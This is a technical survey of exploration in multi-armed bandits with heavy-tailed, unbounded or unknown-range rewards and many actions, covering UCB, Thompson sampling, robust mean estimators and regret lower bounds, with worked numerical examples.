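# Exploration in reinforcement learning with unbounded rewards and large or infinite action spaces

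## The exploration problem and four meanings of unbounded rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent finds out how good an action is only by taking it, so it must choose between exploiting, which means taking the action that looks best on the evidence so far, and exploring, which means taking an action it knows less about in case that one is better. Most theory on how to balance the two assumes that rewards stay within a known range and that there are few actions. Both assumptions can fail in practice. Some video games have no stated maximum score, and an online shop has a huge number of products to recommend.

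### Bandits and regret

The simplest exploration problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A learner has K actions, also called arms, and plays for T rounds, where T is called the horizon. In each round it chooses one action and receives a reward drawn at random from that action's fixed distribution. It does not see the rewards the other actions would have given. The expected reward of action a is called its mean reward, μ(a).

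In reinforcement learning generally, an action also moves the agent from one state to another, which affects the rewards it can get later. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) treats the bandit as the special case with one state, where the agent's actions don't change the state and only the rewards are uncertain.

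The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected reward lost by not playing the best action in every round. If μ* is the largest mean reward and a₁, …, a_T are the actions played, then

R(T) = T·μ* − E[μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_T)].

Equivalently, regret is the sum over actions a of the gap Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a) times the expected number of rounds in which the learner plays a.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 (success) or 0 (failure). The learner has tried actions 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and action 3 five times, with 2 successes. A greedy learner, which always plays the action with the highest success rate so far, would keep playing action 1 almost indefinitely. But if the learner began with a uniform prior over each action's mean reward, action 3 still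 has a probability of about 0.18 of being the best.

Suppose 7,995 rounds remain of a 10,000-round horizon. If the mean of action 3 is 0.7, never trying it again loses 0.1 reward per round, or about 800 in total. If its mean is 0.4, another 160 trials lose only 32. Action 3 is therefore worth trying some more, but further trials of action 2 are almost certainly a waste.

Random exploration ignores this distinction. Under ε-greedy exploration, the learner usually plays the action that currently looks best and otherwise picks one uniformly at random, so action 2 gets as many exploratory trials as action 3. Slivkins (2019) shows in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* that exploration schedules of this kind, which ignore the rewards seen so far, have regret of order at most T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on K. Methods that adapt their exploration to the rewards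 reduce this to about √T.

### Two standard methods

The upper confidence bound method (UCB) gives each action the benefit of the doubt. The learner plays every action once. From then on, in each round, it computes for every action the average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and plays the action with the highest total. In the version that Chen and colleagues analyse, the total is

average reward of a + √(2 log(T²/δ) / N(a)),

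where N(a) is the number of times the learner has played a, and δ is a small allowed probability of error. The bonus is wide enough that the total almost certainly lies above the true mean, so it represents the highest mean that is still plausible.

Slivkins uses the slightly simpler bonus √(2 log T / N(a)). With T = 10,000, the three totals in the example are about 0.74, 0.54 and 2.3, so the learner plays action 3. (A total can exceed 1, the largest possible mean, without doing harm.) If the average for action 3 stays at 0.4, its total falls below action 1's after about 164 trials, and the learner goes back to action 1.

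Thompson sampling explores through random draws instead of a bonus. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the mean reward of each action. In each round it draws one value from each distribution, plays the action with the largest draw, and updates that action's distribution with the reward it receives. If rewards are 1 or 0, the update only requires counting successes and failures. In the example, Russo and colleagues find that the learner would play actions 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which are also the probabilities that each action is the best. The learner draws plausible values for the means rather than for single rewards because uncertainty about a mean shrinks as rewards accumulate, while single rewards remain noisy.

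Both methods require knowing the scale of the rewards. If rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the average of N of them has standard deviation σ/√N, so the UCB bonus must be multiplied by σ. Chen and colleagues set σ to 1, so their formula omits this factor. For rewards in an interval [m, M], the bonus scales with the length M − m instead.

One condition covers both cases. A reward X with mean μ is σ-sub-Gaussian if

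E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(σ²λ²/2) for every real λ,

which means, roughly, that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With σ = 1, as Wang (2026), in *MINTS*, notes, the condition holds for every Gaussian with variance up to 1 and every distribution on an interval of width 2. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, give the general recipe: take any known bound on the exponential moments of the reward, turn it into a bound on the error of the average, and use that as the bonus.

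Thompson sampling depends on the scale through its model of the noise. Wang proves a finite-horizon regret bound for a variant with a prior only on which action is best. The bound holds for 1-sub-Gaussian rewards when the learner's Gaussian model has σ greater than 1, so the model must slightly overstate the noise.

If the scale is set too low, the bonus is too narrow and a few unlucky rewards can make the learner abandon the best action; if it is set too high, the learner explores too much. In the proof by Chen and colleagues, UCB drops an inferior action, with high probability, after trying it more than 8 log(T²/δ)/Δ² times. That threshold grows with the square of the bonus, so overstating σ tenfold raises it a hundredfold.

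### Worst-case and instance-dependent bounds

Two kinds of regret bound are common, and the same algorithm usually has both. For UCB with unit Gaussian noise, means between 0 and 1 and at least as many rounds as actions, Chen and colleagues prove that expected regret is at most

- 8√(KT log(T²/δ)), whatever the mean rewards are;
- 10 log(T²/δ) times the sum of 1/Δ(a) over the inferior actions.

The bound of order √(KT), up to logarithms, is a worst-case bound because it holds for every problem in the class. The constant in the bound of order log T depends on the gaps in the particular problem, so that bound is instance-dependent.

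Thompson sampling has similar guarantees. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) proved logarithmic regret at finite horizons, and their *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) added a worst-case bound of order √(KT log T). Wang gives a bound of order √(KT log K) for his variant.

Regret can grow like log T on every fixed problem and still grow like √T in the worst case, because the worst problem changes with the horizon. With two actions and T = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, log T/Δ is about 46 for a gap Δ of 0.2, about 300 for a gap of 0.03, and over 9,000 for a gap of 0.001. The last figure is meaningless, since a learner who played the wrong action in every round would lose only ΔT = 10. The hardest gap is the one at which the two limits ΔT and log T/Δ are equal. This happens near Δ = √(log T/T), where both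 are about √(T log T). At a longer horizon that gap becomes easy to detect, and a smaller one is the hardest. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) makes the same point about small gaps, where the logarithmic formula gives a large value even though regret is small by definition.

The worst-case bound is the safer guide for choosing a method when the horizon is short or the gaps are unknown. The instance-dependent bound is informative when the gaps are large enough for the learner to detect well before the horizon.

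No method can do much better in the worst case. Slivkins proves a lower bound on regret of order √(KT) using problems in which one action is slightly better than all the others. The learner needs about 1/ε² trials of an action to detect an advantage of size ε. When ε is near √(K/T), the learner runs out of rounds before it can test every action that many times.

### What "unbounded" can mean

Slivkins lists bounded rewards among the essential assumptions of the basic model. Papers that drop this assumption use "unbounded" to describe at least four different situations.

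| Situation | What has no known limit | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed noise | A single reward, though extreme values are very rare | Nothing essential, if σ is known |
| Unknown range | Nothing, but the learner does not know the limits | The tuning of the bonus |
| Heavy tails | A single reward, and extreme values are not so rare | The average as an estimate of the mean |
| Unlimited means | The mean reward, across the set of actions | The benchmark |

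Light-tailed noise is the mildest case. Gaussian rewards can take any value, yet the bounds above hold for them. Xu and Klabjan (2020) use "unbounded" in this sense in *Regret Bounds and Reinforcement Learning Exploration of EXP-based Algorithms*. They study algorithms that give each action a weight that grows exponentially with its estimated reward. Existing proofs assumed bounded rewards, so Xu and Klabjan cut off the tails, apply the bounded result to what remains, and control the probability that a reward falls in the tails. They get regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for sufficiently large T. They also show that no strategy has sublinear regret below some horizon that depends on the problem.

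When the range is unknown, the average is still a good estimate, but the learner cannot tell how large to make the bonus. Hadiji and Stoltz (2020), in *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits*, prove that no strategy can keep both the log T rate and the √T rate when the range is unknown. The same practical tuning difficulty arises in a sub-Gaussian problem with unknown σ.

Heavy-tailed rewards make the sample mean unreliable. The learner knows only that E|X|^(1+ε) ≤ u for some ε between 0 and 1, so the variance may be infinite and one enormous reward can distort the average for a long time. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's method doesn't apply if the exponential moments are infinite, so the learner needs a more robust estimate of the mean.

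Some results under weaker tail assumptions are more limited than they appear. Assuming only finite variances and a unique best action, Wang proves logarithmic regret for almost every run as T goes to infinity. This does not bound expected regret at a given horizon, which a few very bad runs can dominate.

Unbounded mean rewards are a different problem. Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy (2024), in *Exploration Unbound*, call rewards bounded if a single number exceeds the expected reward of every action, and unbounded otherwise. By this definition, the Gaussian bandit of Chen and colleagues is bounded, although its individual rewards have no limit. The main example in *Exploration Unbound* has unbounded rewards but no reward noise, so trying an action once reveals its exact reward.

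If the mean rewards have no upper limit, μ* is infinite and every strategy has infinite regret, so regret cannot distinguish good strategies from bad ones. This can happen only with infinitely many actions, since any finite set of finite means has a largest member. If the means approach an upper limit without reaching it, that limit can replace μ* in the definition of regret. Without such a limit, the learner needs another standard, such as a chosen reference policy or overtaking optimality, which compares running totals as the horizon grows.

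These situations can occur together. For example, a problem may have both heavy tails and unlimited means, and estimating each mean more accurately would then not fix the benchmark.

### When there are too many actions

A large set of actions causes trouble even if every reward lies between 0 and 1. Regret then cannot exceed T, but √(KT) does once K is larger than T, so a bound of order √(KT) gives no information from that point. Explicit constants make this happen with fewer actions. With T = 10,000, the worst-case bound of Chen and colleagues exceeds 10,000 from nine actions on, even with the most favourable δ. The theorem describes how regret grows but predicts actual losses poorly, so this does not mean UCB performs badly with nine actions.

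When the number of actions K exceeds the number of rounds T, sharper analysis cannot remove the problem. Hadiji and Stoltz cite a lower bound on regret of (1/20)·min{√(KT), T} for rewards in [0, 1], so when K ≥ T, every strategy has regret of at least T/20 on some bandit problem. If only one action is good and there are more actions than rounds, the learner will probably never try the good one.

UCB runs into difficulty well before K reaches T. It begins by playing every action once, and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) points out that this alone incurs regret of order K. The paper assumes that mean rewards are drawn from a prior distribution under which near-best actions are reasonably common. Regret of about √T is then possible, but standard UCB explores too much once K exceeds √T, which is only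 100 actions for a horizon of 10,000. The lower regret depends entirely on the assumption about how common good actions are. To do well with very many actions, a learner needs a similar assumption, a structure that links the actions, or a less demanding benchmark.

### Questions to ask of a guarantee

1. How heavy can the tails of a single reward be, and does the method's estimate of the mean suit them?
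2. Which constants must the user supply, such as a range, a σ or a moment bound, and what happens if they are wrong?
3. How does the number of actions compare with the horizon, and if the actions are unrelated, how common does the proof assume good ones to be?
4. If the proof relies on a structure linking the actions, is there reason to believe in that structure for the application at hand?
5. What is the comparator, and does it exist and have a finite value?
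6. Does the learner eventually stop exploring, and is stopping sensible if a better action always remains to be found?
7. If the best action is out of reach, what does the learner try to learn instead?
8. Does the proof allow actions to change the state, or does it cover only bandits?
9. If the actions are responses from a language model, which of these assumptions still hold?

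## Estimating an action's value when single rewards can be very large

UCB still works with heavy-tailed rewards if the learner replaces the average with a more robust estimate of the mean and matches the bonus to that estimate. Suppose there are finitely many actions, and the learner knows ε and u such that every action's reward X satisfies the heavy-tail condition E|X|^(1+ε) ≤ u. (This ε is unrelated to ε-greedy exploration.) At ε = 1, the largest value considered, the condition bounds the mean square of the rewards, so their variance is finite. Smaller values of ε allow heavier tails.

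### How the sample mean fails

An action that gives a reward of 100 with probability 1/1,000 and 0 otherwise has a mean of 0.1. Since 100^1.5 = 1,000, it satisfies the condition with ε = 0.5 and u = 1. After 100 trials, there is a 90% chance that the learner has seen only zeros, so the average is 0. Otherwise the average is at least 1, ten times the true mean. A single early reward of 100 also keeps the average above the true mean until the 1,000th trial, so a poor action of this kind can look good for a long time.

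More trials help, but UCB needs the error to exceed the bonus only very rarely, typically with probability δ = 1/t² in round t, which is 10^(−12) by round 1,000,000. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, explain that if rewards have variance σ² and nothing else is known, the best general guarantee for the average of n rewards is essentially Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the error by σ/√(nδ) with probability at least 1 − δ. For normal rewards, the bound at the same probability is σ√(2 log(2/δ)/n). With σ = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 10^(−12), the first bound is 10,000 and the second is 0.075.

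The central limit theorem does not close this gap, because it gives normal-looking errors only in the limit, and a bandit learner needs a guarantee at every sample size. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) uses jackpot distributions like the one above to show that large errors of the sample mean can be this common, up to a constant factor, so a better proof would not close the gap either.

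### Three better estimators

The simplest repair is the truncated mean. The learner counts a reward as zero if its size exceeds a threshold, and then averages as usual. For the i-th reward from an action, the threshold is (u·i/log(1/δ))^(1/(1+ε)). Bubeck and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate exceeds the true mean by no more than

4·u^(1/(1+ε))·(log(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε)),

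and the same limit holds for errors in the other direction. This limit is the confidence width, and it serves as the UCB bonus. Truncating at a level B shifts the mean by at most u/B^ε, and the rewards that remain are bounded, so their average behaves well. A higher threshold means less bias and more noise. The formula balances the two and lets the threshold rise with i, so that the bias dies away.

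In the jackpot example, with δ = 10^(−12), the threshold does not reach 100 until about the 27,600th reward, so after 10,000 rewards the estimate is exactly 0, however many jackpots the action has produced. The width at that point is 0.56, which easily covers the true mean of 0.1. Truncation therefore doesn't locate the mean any sooner than averaging does, but it gives the learner a known and fairly small limit on the error.

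Truncation has the drawback of being centred on zero. Adding 1,000 to every reward doesn't change the problem, but at ε = 1 it requires a u of about a million.

The median of means avoids this. The learner splits the rewards into k blocks of equal size without looking at their values, averages each block, and takes the median of the block averages. Suppose an action has paid these twelve rewards:

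1, 3, 2, 0, 2, 1, 90, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3.

The sample mean is 9.33, and the single reward of 90 accounts for 7.5 of it. Three blocks of four have averages of 1.5, 24 and 2.5, so the median of means is 2.5. The large reward inflates only one of the three averages, so the median is still one of the other two. If the 4 in the last block had been 80, two of the averages would be inflated, and the estimate would be the last block's new average of 21.5.

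The median of means (2.5) may be closer to the true mean than the sample mean (9.33), depending on how often the action gives a reward of 90. If it does so once in a thousand trials, those rewards add only 0.09 to the true mean. If it does so once in twelve, the sample mean is about right and the median of means is much too low. Twelve rewards are too few to tell which is the case, so the confidence interval is very wide.

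Lugosi and Mendelson give a short proof that the method works when the variance is finite. With m rewards in a block, Chebyshev's inequality puts each block average within 2σ/√m of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median of the k block averages can miss by more than that only if at least half of them do, which has probability at most e^(−k/8). Choosing k = 8 log(1/δ), rounded up, makes this probability at most δ and gives a width of σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n). For δ = 10^(−12) the learner needs 222 blocks, so the example with three blocks of four rewards is only an illustration.

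If the variance is infinite, the same procedure has a width of 8·(12·v^(1/ε)·log(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε)), where v bounds E|X − μ|^(1+ε), the moment around the mean. Calculating the estimate doesn't require ε or v, but calculating the width does. Tamás, Szentpéteri and Csáji (2024) point out in *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* that a UCB learner built on this procedure therefore has to know both.

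Catoni's estimator softens large rewards instead of removing or outvoting them. The sample mean is the number y for which the differences X_i − y add up to zero. Catoni's estimate is the y for which the terms ψ(α(X_i − y)) add up to zero, where

ψ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0, and ψ(x) = −log(1 − x + x²/2) for x < 0.

Near zero, ψ(x) is almost equal to x, so ordinary rewards count about as usual. Far from zero it grows only logarithmically, so a scaled difference of 100 counts as about 8.5. The scale α is close to √(2 log(1/δ)/(nσ²)). The learner can find y numerically because the sum falls steadily as y rises. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate is within σ√(2 log(1/δ)/(n − 2 log(1/δ))) of the action's true mean reward. Lugosi and Mendelson note that the constant √2 is the best possible. The guarantee requires a known, finite upper bound on the variance.

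The table compares the methods for σ = 1, n = 10,000, δ = 10^(−12) and a true mean near zero, so that u = 1 holds at ε = 1.

| Estimator | Width | What the estimate itself requires | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 10,000 | Nothing | Constant |
| Truncated mean | 0.21 | δ, ε and u | Constant |
| Median of means | 0.30 | δ | About log(1/δ) numbers |
| Catoni | 0.07 | δ and a variance bound | Every reward |

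Catoni's estimator is the natural choice when the variance is finite and the learner has plenty of storage. The truncated mean suits a learner that must update quickly, if rewards are centred near zero. The median of means is the safest of the three when rewards may be far from zero or the variance may be infinite.

Lugosi and Mendelson report a lower bound of (v^(1/ε)·log(2/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε)) on the error of any estimator. The width of the median of means matches this bound apart from constants, so a better estimator could improve only the constants. Halving the error therefore takes 4 times as many rewards at ε = 1, 8 times as many at ε = 0.5 and 2,048 times as many at ε = 0.1.

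### Robust UCB

Bubeck and colleagues put these estimators into UCB and call the result robust UCB. In round t, the learner estimates each action's mean with δ = 1/t², adds the width for that δ, and plays the action with the highest total. An untried action has an infinite total. With the truncated mean, the total for action a is

truncated mean of a + 4·u^(1/(1+ε))·(2 log t/N(a))^(ε/(1+ε)).

Catoni's width is valid only with enough rewards, so that version also gives an action an infinite total until the learner has tried it 8 log t times, which is about 111 times by round 1,000,000.

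The regret analysis follows the one for ordinary UCB. An inferior action stops attracting plays once its width is less than half its gap Δ. Solving for the number of plays gives a constant times u^(1/ε)·Δ^(−(1+ε)/ε)·log T. Each play costs Δ, so the instance-dependent bound is of order

(u/Δ)^(1/ε)·log T, summed over the inferior actions.

When ε = 1, this is log T/Δ, the same order as for rewards between 0 and 1. A known bound on the variance is therefore enough to get the standard rate, and lighter tails would improve only the constants.

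The constants printed in this theorem are too small by a factor of 2^((1+ε)/ε), which is 4 at ε = 1 and 2,048 at ε = 0.1. The 2012 proof uses a play count that reduces the width to Δ, but the argument needs Δ/2. This error affects numerical values computed from the theorem, but not the dependence on T, Δ and u.

The gaps matter much more when ε is below 1. With u = 1, a gap of 0.1 and T = 1,000,000, the expression (u/Δ)^(1/ε)·log T is about 138 at ε = 1 and 1,380 at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.1 it is about 10^11, far more than the 100,000 the learner could possibly lose.

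As with ordinary UCB, the worst-case bound comes from the hardest gap. With u = 1 and logarithms left out, this is Δ = (K/T)^(ε/(1+ε)). Multiplying by T, and restoring u, gives the rate

u^(1/(1+ε))·K^(ε/(1+ε))·T^(1/(1+ε)).

This expression equals the familiar √(KT) when ε = 1 and u = 1. For K = 10, T = 1,000,000 and u = 1, the expression is about 3,200 at ε = 1, 21,500 at ε = 0.5 and 351,000 at ε = 0.1.

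### Why no method can do much better

Bubeck and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least this order on some problem.

Suppose all ten actions always pay 0. Over 1,000,000 rounds, the learner plays at least one of them no more than 100,000 times on average. Now suppose that action instead pays a jackpot with probability 1/100,000 per play. Until a jackpot arrives, the learner sees only zeros and behaves as before. The chance that no jackpot arrives is at least about 37%, and in that case the learner typically misses out on the action's mean reward in most rounds.

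The size of the loss depends on how large the jackpot can be. A jackpot J with probability p satisfies the moment condition if p·J^(1+ε) ≤ u. The figures below use u = 1 and p = 1/100,000.

| ε | Largest jackpot | Mean reward of that action | Mean × 1,000,000 rounds | Rounds until the rate falls to 0.01 per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 316 | 0.0032 | 3,200 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,150 | 0.0215 | 21,500 | 10 million |
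| 0.1 | 35,100 | 0.351 | 351,000 | 10^23 |

The fourth column reproduces the worst-case rate, and the argument shows that regret must be at least about a third of it.

The table also shows why the rate becomes linear in T as ε goes to 0. The moment condition then limits little more than the average size of the rewards, so a rare reward can grow almost in inverse proportion to its probability. In the limit, an action can give a reward of 100,000 once in 100,000 trials, for a mean of 1, yet give nothing in all the trials the learner has time to run. A longer horizon does not help, because the reward can then be even rarer and larger.

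In the published proof, the inferior actions give the same large reward as the best action, but half as often. This reduces the problem to a bandit with two possible rewards, for which lower bounds already existed. The same construction gives the instance-dependent lower bound. For a gap of Δ, the best action gives the large reward with probability (2Δ)^((1+ε)/ε), and distinguishing that probability from half of it takes on the order of log T divided by that probability trials. Each trial of an inferior action loses Δ in expected reward, so the regret is of order log T/Δ^(1/ε), which matches robust UCB. This bound applies to algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem in the class.

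Later algorithms have closed the remaining gaps. *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues, 2023) lists Robust MOSS, which removes the leftover logarithm from the worst-case bound, and KL_inf-UCB, which attains the best possible constant in front of log T as T grows. KL_inf-UCB sets an action's total to the largest mean of any distribution that satisfies the moment condition and is still plausible given the observed rewards. In *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, Panda and Agrawal (2026) extend KL_inf-UCB's guarantee to a wider class of distributions, but note that computing the totals can be demanding. Robust MOSS and KL_inf-UCB both need ε and u.

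### What happens if ε or u is wrong

Setting ε too high or u too low underestimates how heavy the reward tails are. The exploration bonus is then too small, as it is when σ is set too low in ordinary UCB, and with the truncated mean, the truncation threshold is also too low.

The jackpot action from the start of the section shows how bad this can be. Its mean is 0.1, and suppose the only alternative always gives a reward of 0.08. The learner assumes ε = 1 and u = 1, although the true mean square of the jackpot action is 10. As long as the threshold is below 100, every jackpot counts as zero, so the action's total is just its bonus, 4√(2 log t/n). The learner plays the action only while that bonus is at least 0.08, which means at most 5,000 log t times. At that count the threshold is only 50, so it never reaches 100 at any horizon. In 1,000,000 rounds the learner may collect dozens of jackpots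 without counting any of them. It loses 0.02 in every round in which it plays the steady action, so its regret is linear in T.

With the correct ε of 0.5, the threshold passes 100 long before the bonus becomes small. The learner would eventually settle on the better action, but it would still play both often after a million rounds because a gap of 0.02 is hard to detect with such tails.

Errors of this kind also harm learners that do not truncate. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study a UCB method tuned for normal rewards with a known variance. If the best action's variance is larger than the assumed value, expected regret can grow as a power of T, and the power approaches 1 as the mismatch grows. Large regret typically arises when the best action gives low rewards in its first few trials and the learner then rarely returns to it. Ashutosh, Kagrecha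 and colleagues (2020), in *Bandit algorithms*, prove that any algorithm with logarithmic regret under one fixed moment bound has regret that grows as a power of T on some problem that violates the bound.

An optimistic error is hard to detect from the learner's own records, because a good action that the learner neglects has a low estimate and few recent trials, just as a poor action would. Most runs may still go well, with the losses concentrated in the few where the best action's early rewards were low.

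Setting ε too low or u too high makes the learner explore too much instead. The guarantee usually still holds, because the true rewards satisfy the looser condition. If u is ten times too large, the instance-dependent bound rises by a factor of 10 at ε = 1 and 100 at ε = 0.5. Assuming ε = 0.5 when the true value is 1 raises the number of trials per inferior action about tenfold for a gap of 0.1 and u = 1, ignoring constants. This error is visible because the bonuses far outweigh the estimates, so the learner keeps dividing its plays almost evenly among the actions long after their estimates have separated.

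When the two errors are equally likely, it is therefore better to be somewhat too cautious, at least if ε is not close to 0. Ashutosh and colleagues simulated two actions with normally distributed rewards, the better of which had a standard deviation of 10. A learner that based its bonus on a rough guess of 8 had lower regret than one that started with a much narrower bonus and widened it slowly. Fan and Glynn show that extra exploration also makes very high regret rarer. For the algorithms they study, the probability of regret above x falls roughly as 1/x over a wide range, even when the assumptions are correct. Exploring 1 + b times as much makes this probability fall at least as fast as 1/x^(1+b).

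The observed rewards help little in choosing ε and u. As *Visible Tails* (Do and Nguyen, 2026) explains, a run of small rewards could come from a poor action or from an excellent one whose large rewards have not yet appeared.

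## Exploring when the range or the tail of the rewards is unknown

A learner that does not know how large rewards can be cannot have logarithmic regret on every problem, even if all rewards are bounded, because an action that has given low rewards so far may still give large ones. Do and Nguyen prove this with two actions, the first of which always gives a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0. A learner with logarithmic regret tries the second action only about C log T times in T rounds, for some constant C. With C = 10 and T = 1,000,000, that is 138 trials.

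Suppose instead that this action pays 200 with probability 1/100 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 2. There is a 25% chance that 138 trials produce only zeros. In that case, a learner that does not randomise makes the same choices as before and loses 1 in nearly every round, so its expected regret is about 250,000. As T grows, the chance of seeing only zeros falls roughly like T^(−0.1), so regret grows at least like T^0.9. A larger C does not help, because the large reward can be even rarer.

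### Bounded rewards with an unknown range

When rewards lie in an interval [m, M] whose ends are unknown, Hadiji and Stoltz's strategy still has worst-case regret of order (M − m)√(KT), up to a logarithmic factor. Any strategy that achieves this √T worst-case rate must also have regret of order √T on easy problems, instead of log T.

The two-action example shows why. Suppose a learner guarantees that its regret over 1,000,000 rounds is at most 1,000 times the range, whatever the range is. Let the doubtful action give a reward of J with probability 2/J, so its mean is again 2. If the learner sees only zeros from this action, its regret is close to 1,000,000. The guarantee limits regret to 1,000·J, so the chance of seeing only zeros must be at most about J/1,000. For J = 125 this limit is 1/8, and the learner needs 129 trials to meet it. It must make these trials even when the action is worthless,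 because it cannot know that beforehand.

At T = 10^10, with a regret guarantee of 100,000 times the range, the same calculation gives about 13,000 trials. The number of trials grows a hundredfold, in proportion to √T, while log T rises only from 14 to 23. In general, if worst-case regret is at most Φ times the range, the learner must try an apparently worthless action on the order of T/Φ times.

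A learner can bring its regret arbitrarily close to log T growth on each fixed problem by increasing the UCB bonus very slowly over time, but its worst-case regret is then almost linear in T. A reliable upper bound on the range is therefore useful even if it is loose, because overstating the range increases exploration only by a constant factor, and exploration still grows like log T.

### When an adversary sets the rewards

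In an adversarial bandit, an adversary chooses the rewards of all actions in every round, and regret is the difference between the total reward of the best single action and the learner's total. Hadiji and Stoltz's worst-case guarantee also holds here, provided the adversary fixes the rewards in advance and keeps them within some bounded range.

Much of the work on unknown ranges concerns scale-free algorithms, whose choices stay the same if every reward is multiplied by the same positive constant. Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven (2025), in *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate*, note that a scale-free algorithm adapts to the range, though an algorithm can adapt without being scale-free.

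Moulin and colleagues study prediction with expert advice, where the learner sees the losses of all K options in every round. Their algorithm has regret of order √(θT log K) without knowing the bound θ on the second moment of the losses. This is the usual rate, so not knowing θ increases the regret by at most a constant factor. A learner that sees every option's outcome cannot miss a large reward by failing to try the right action. The difficulty in bandits therefore comes from heavy tails combined with seeing only the chosen action's reward.

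They also point out that many earlier adaptive bounds add the largest single loss to the main rate as if it were negligible, which can make the guarantee much weaker than it looks. Suppose each of the KT losses equals √(KT) with probability 1/(KT) and is 0 otherwise. Each loss has second moment 1, but the expected largest loss is at least √(KT)/2. With K = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000, this lower bound is about 15,800, while √(T log K) is only about 2,600.

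Xu and Klabjan prove √T bounds for exponential-weight algorithms with unbounded rewards, but they assume the rewards are random and sub-Gaussian, so their bounds do not settle the adversarial case. The bounds are also multiplied by the cut-off beyond which they treat rewards as negligible. This cut-off must grow with T because rewards have to stay below it in all T rounds, and the growth is unimportant only when the horizon is long.

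Their lower bound for short horizons is not specific to unbounded rewards either. For two actions with normally distributed rewards whose means differ by 0.001, it implies that regret grows linearly for about the first 600 rounds. No learner could detect so small a gap that quickly with bounded rewards of similar spread either.

### Heavy tails with an unknown moment bound

With heavy tails, a learner that does not know both ε and u also cannot match the worst-case rate it could reach by knowing them. Genalti and colleagues proved this for each parameter separately. If the learner knows ε but not which of two moment bounds u < u′ applies, its regret on some problem exceeds that rate by a factor of order (u′/u)^(ε/(1+ε)²), for large enough T. At ε = 1 the exponent is 1/4, so if u′ is 10,000 times u, the factor is about 10. If the learner knows that u = 1 but does not know ε, the factor can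 be of order T^(1/16).

The theorem for unknown u also states that regret divided by u^(1/(1+ε)) has no upper limit at a given horizon. This cannot be literally true, because two means differ by at most 2u^(1/(1+ε)), so the ratio is at most 2T at horizon T. The horizon therefore limits how much the factor can grow with u′/u.

These results did not settle how much worse the best adaptive strategy must be. In 2025, Genalti and Metelli published an open problem at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT). They asked what the best rates are without knowledge of the parameters, which algorithms attain them, and whether there is a best extra assumption that restores the known-parameter rates. They answered the first two questions in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2026).

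They describe a strategy by two rates:

- Φ_free is the worst-case rate. Regret is at most u^(1/(1+ε))·Φ_free for every u.
- Φ_dep is the rate on a fixed problem. For large T, regret is at most about Φ_dep times the sum of the gaps, so Φ_dep is roughly the number of times the learner tries each inferior action.

If the learner knows ε but not u, and Φ_free grows more slowly than T, then for large T

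Φ_dep · Φ_free^((1+ε)/ε) ≥ c·T^((1+ε)/ε),

where c > 0 depends only on ε. The proof is a change of measure, which means that it compares the learner's behaviour on two problems that usually produce the same observations. It follows the method that Hadiji and Stoltz developed for bounded rewards.

1. In the baseline problem, action 1 always pays Δ and every other action always pays 0.
2. In the alternative, one of the worthless actions pays 2Δ/p with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 2Δ, so it is now the best action.
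3. The new action has u^(1/(1+ε)) = 2Δ·p^(−ε/(1+ε)), and the worst-case guarantee allows a regret of Φ_free times this. With p = (16Φ_free/T)^((1+ε)/ε), the allowance is exactly ΔT/8, so the learner must play the new action in at least 7/8 of the rounds on average.
4. The two problems look the same until a large reward arrives, which takes about 1/p trials. The learner must therefore try the action on the order of 1/p times in the baseline problem too, and 1/p is of order (T/Φ_free)^((1+ε)/ε).

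Bounded rewards differ only in step 3. If the large reward becomes 100 times larger and its mean stays the same, the range also becomes 100 times larger, but at ε = 1 the scale √u becomes only 10 times larger. A guarantee that scales with √u therefore allows much less regret than one that scales with the range, so the learner has to search for much rarer rewards.

The same argument gives the best possible worst-case rate. The guarantee must also hold for the baseline problem, where u^(1/(1+ε)) = Δ, so with two actions there can be at most Φ_free wasted trials. Combined with step 4, this implies that Φ_free is at least of order T^((1+ε)/(1+2ε)). At ε = 1 this is T^(2/3), compared with √T when u is known. For bounded rewards, the corresponding condition requires T/Φ_free to be at most of order Φ_free. A rate of √T satisfies this, so it remains possible.

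The table shows the trade-off for two actions and T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants. The scale is the range for bounded rewards and √u for heavy-tailed rewards with ε = 1.

| Worst-case regret ÷ scale | Trials of an inferior action, range unknown | Trials of an inferior action, u unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Not attainable |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
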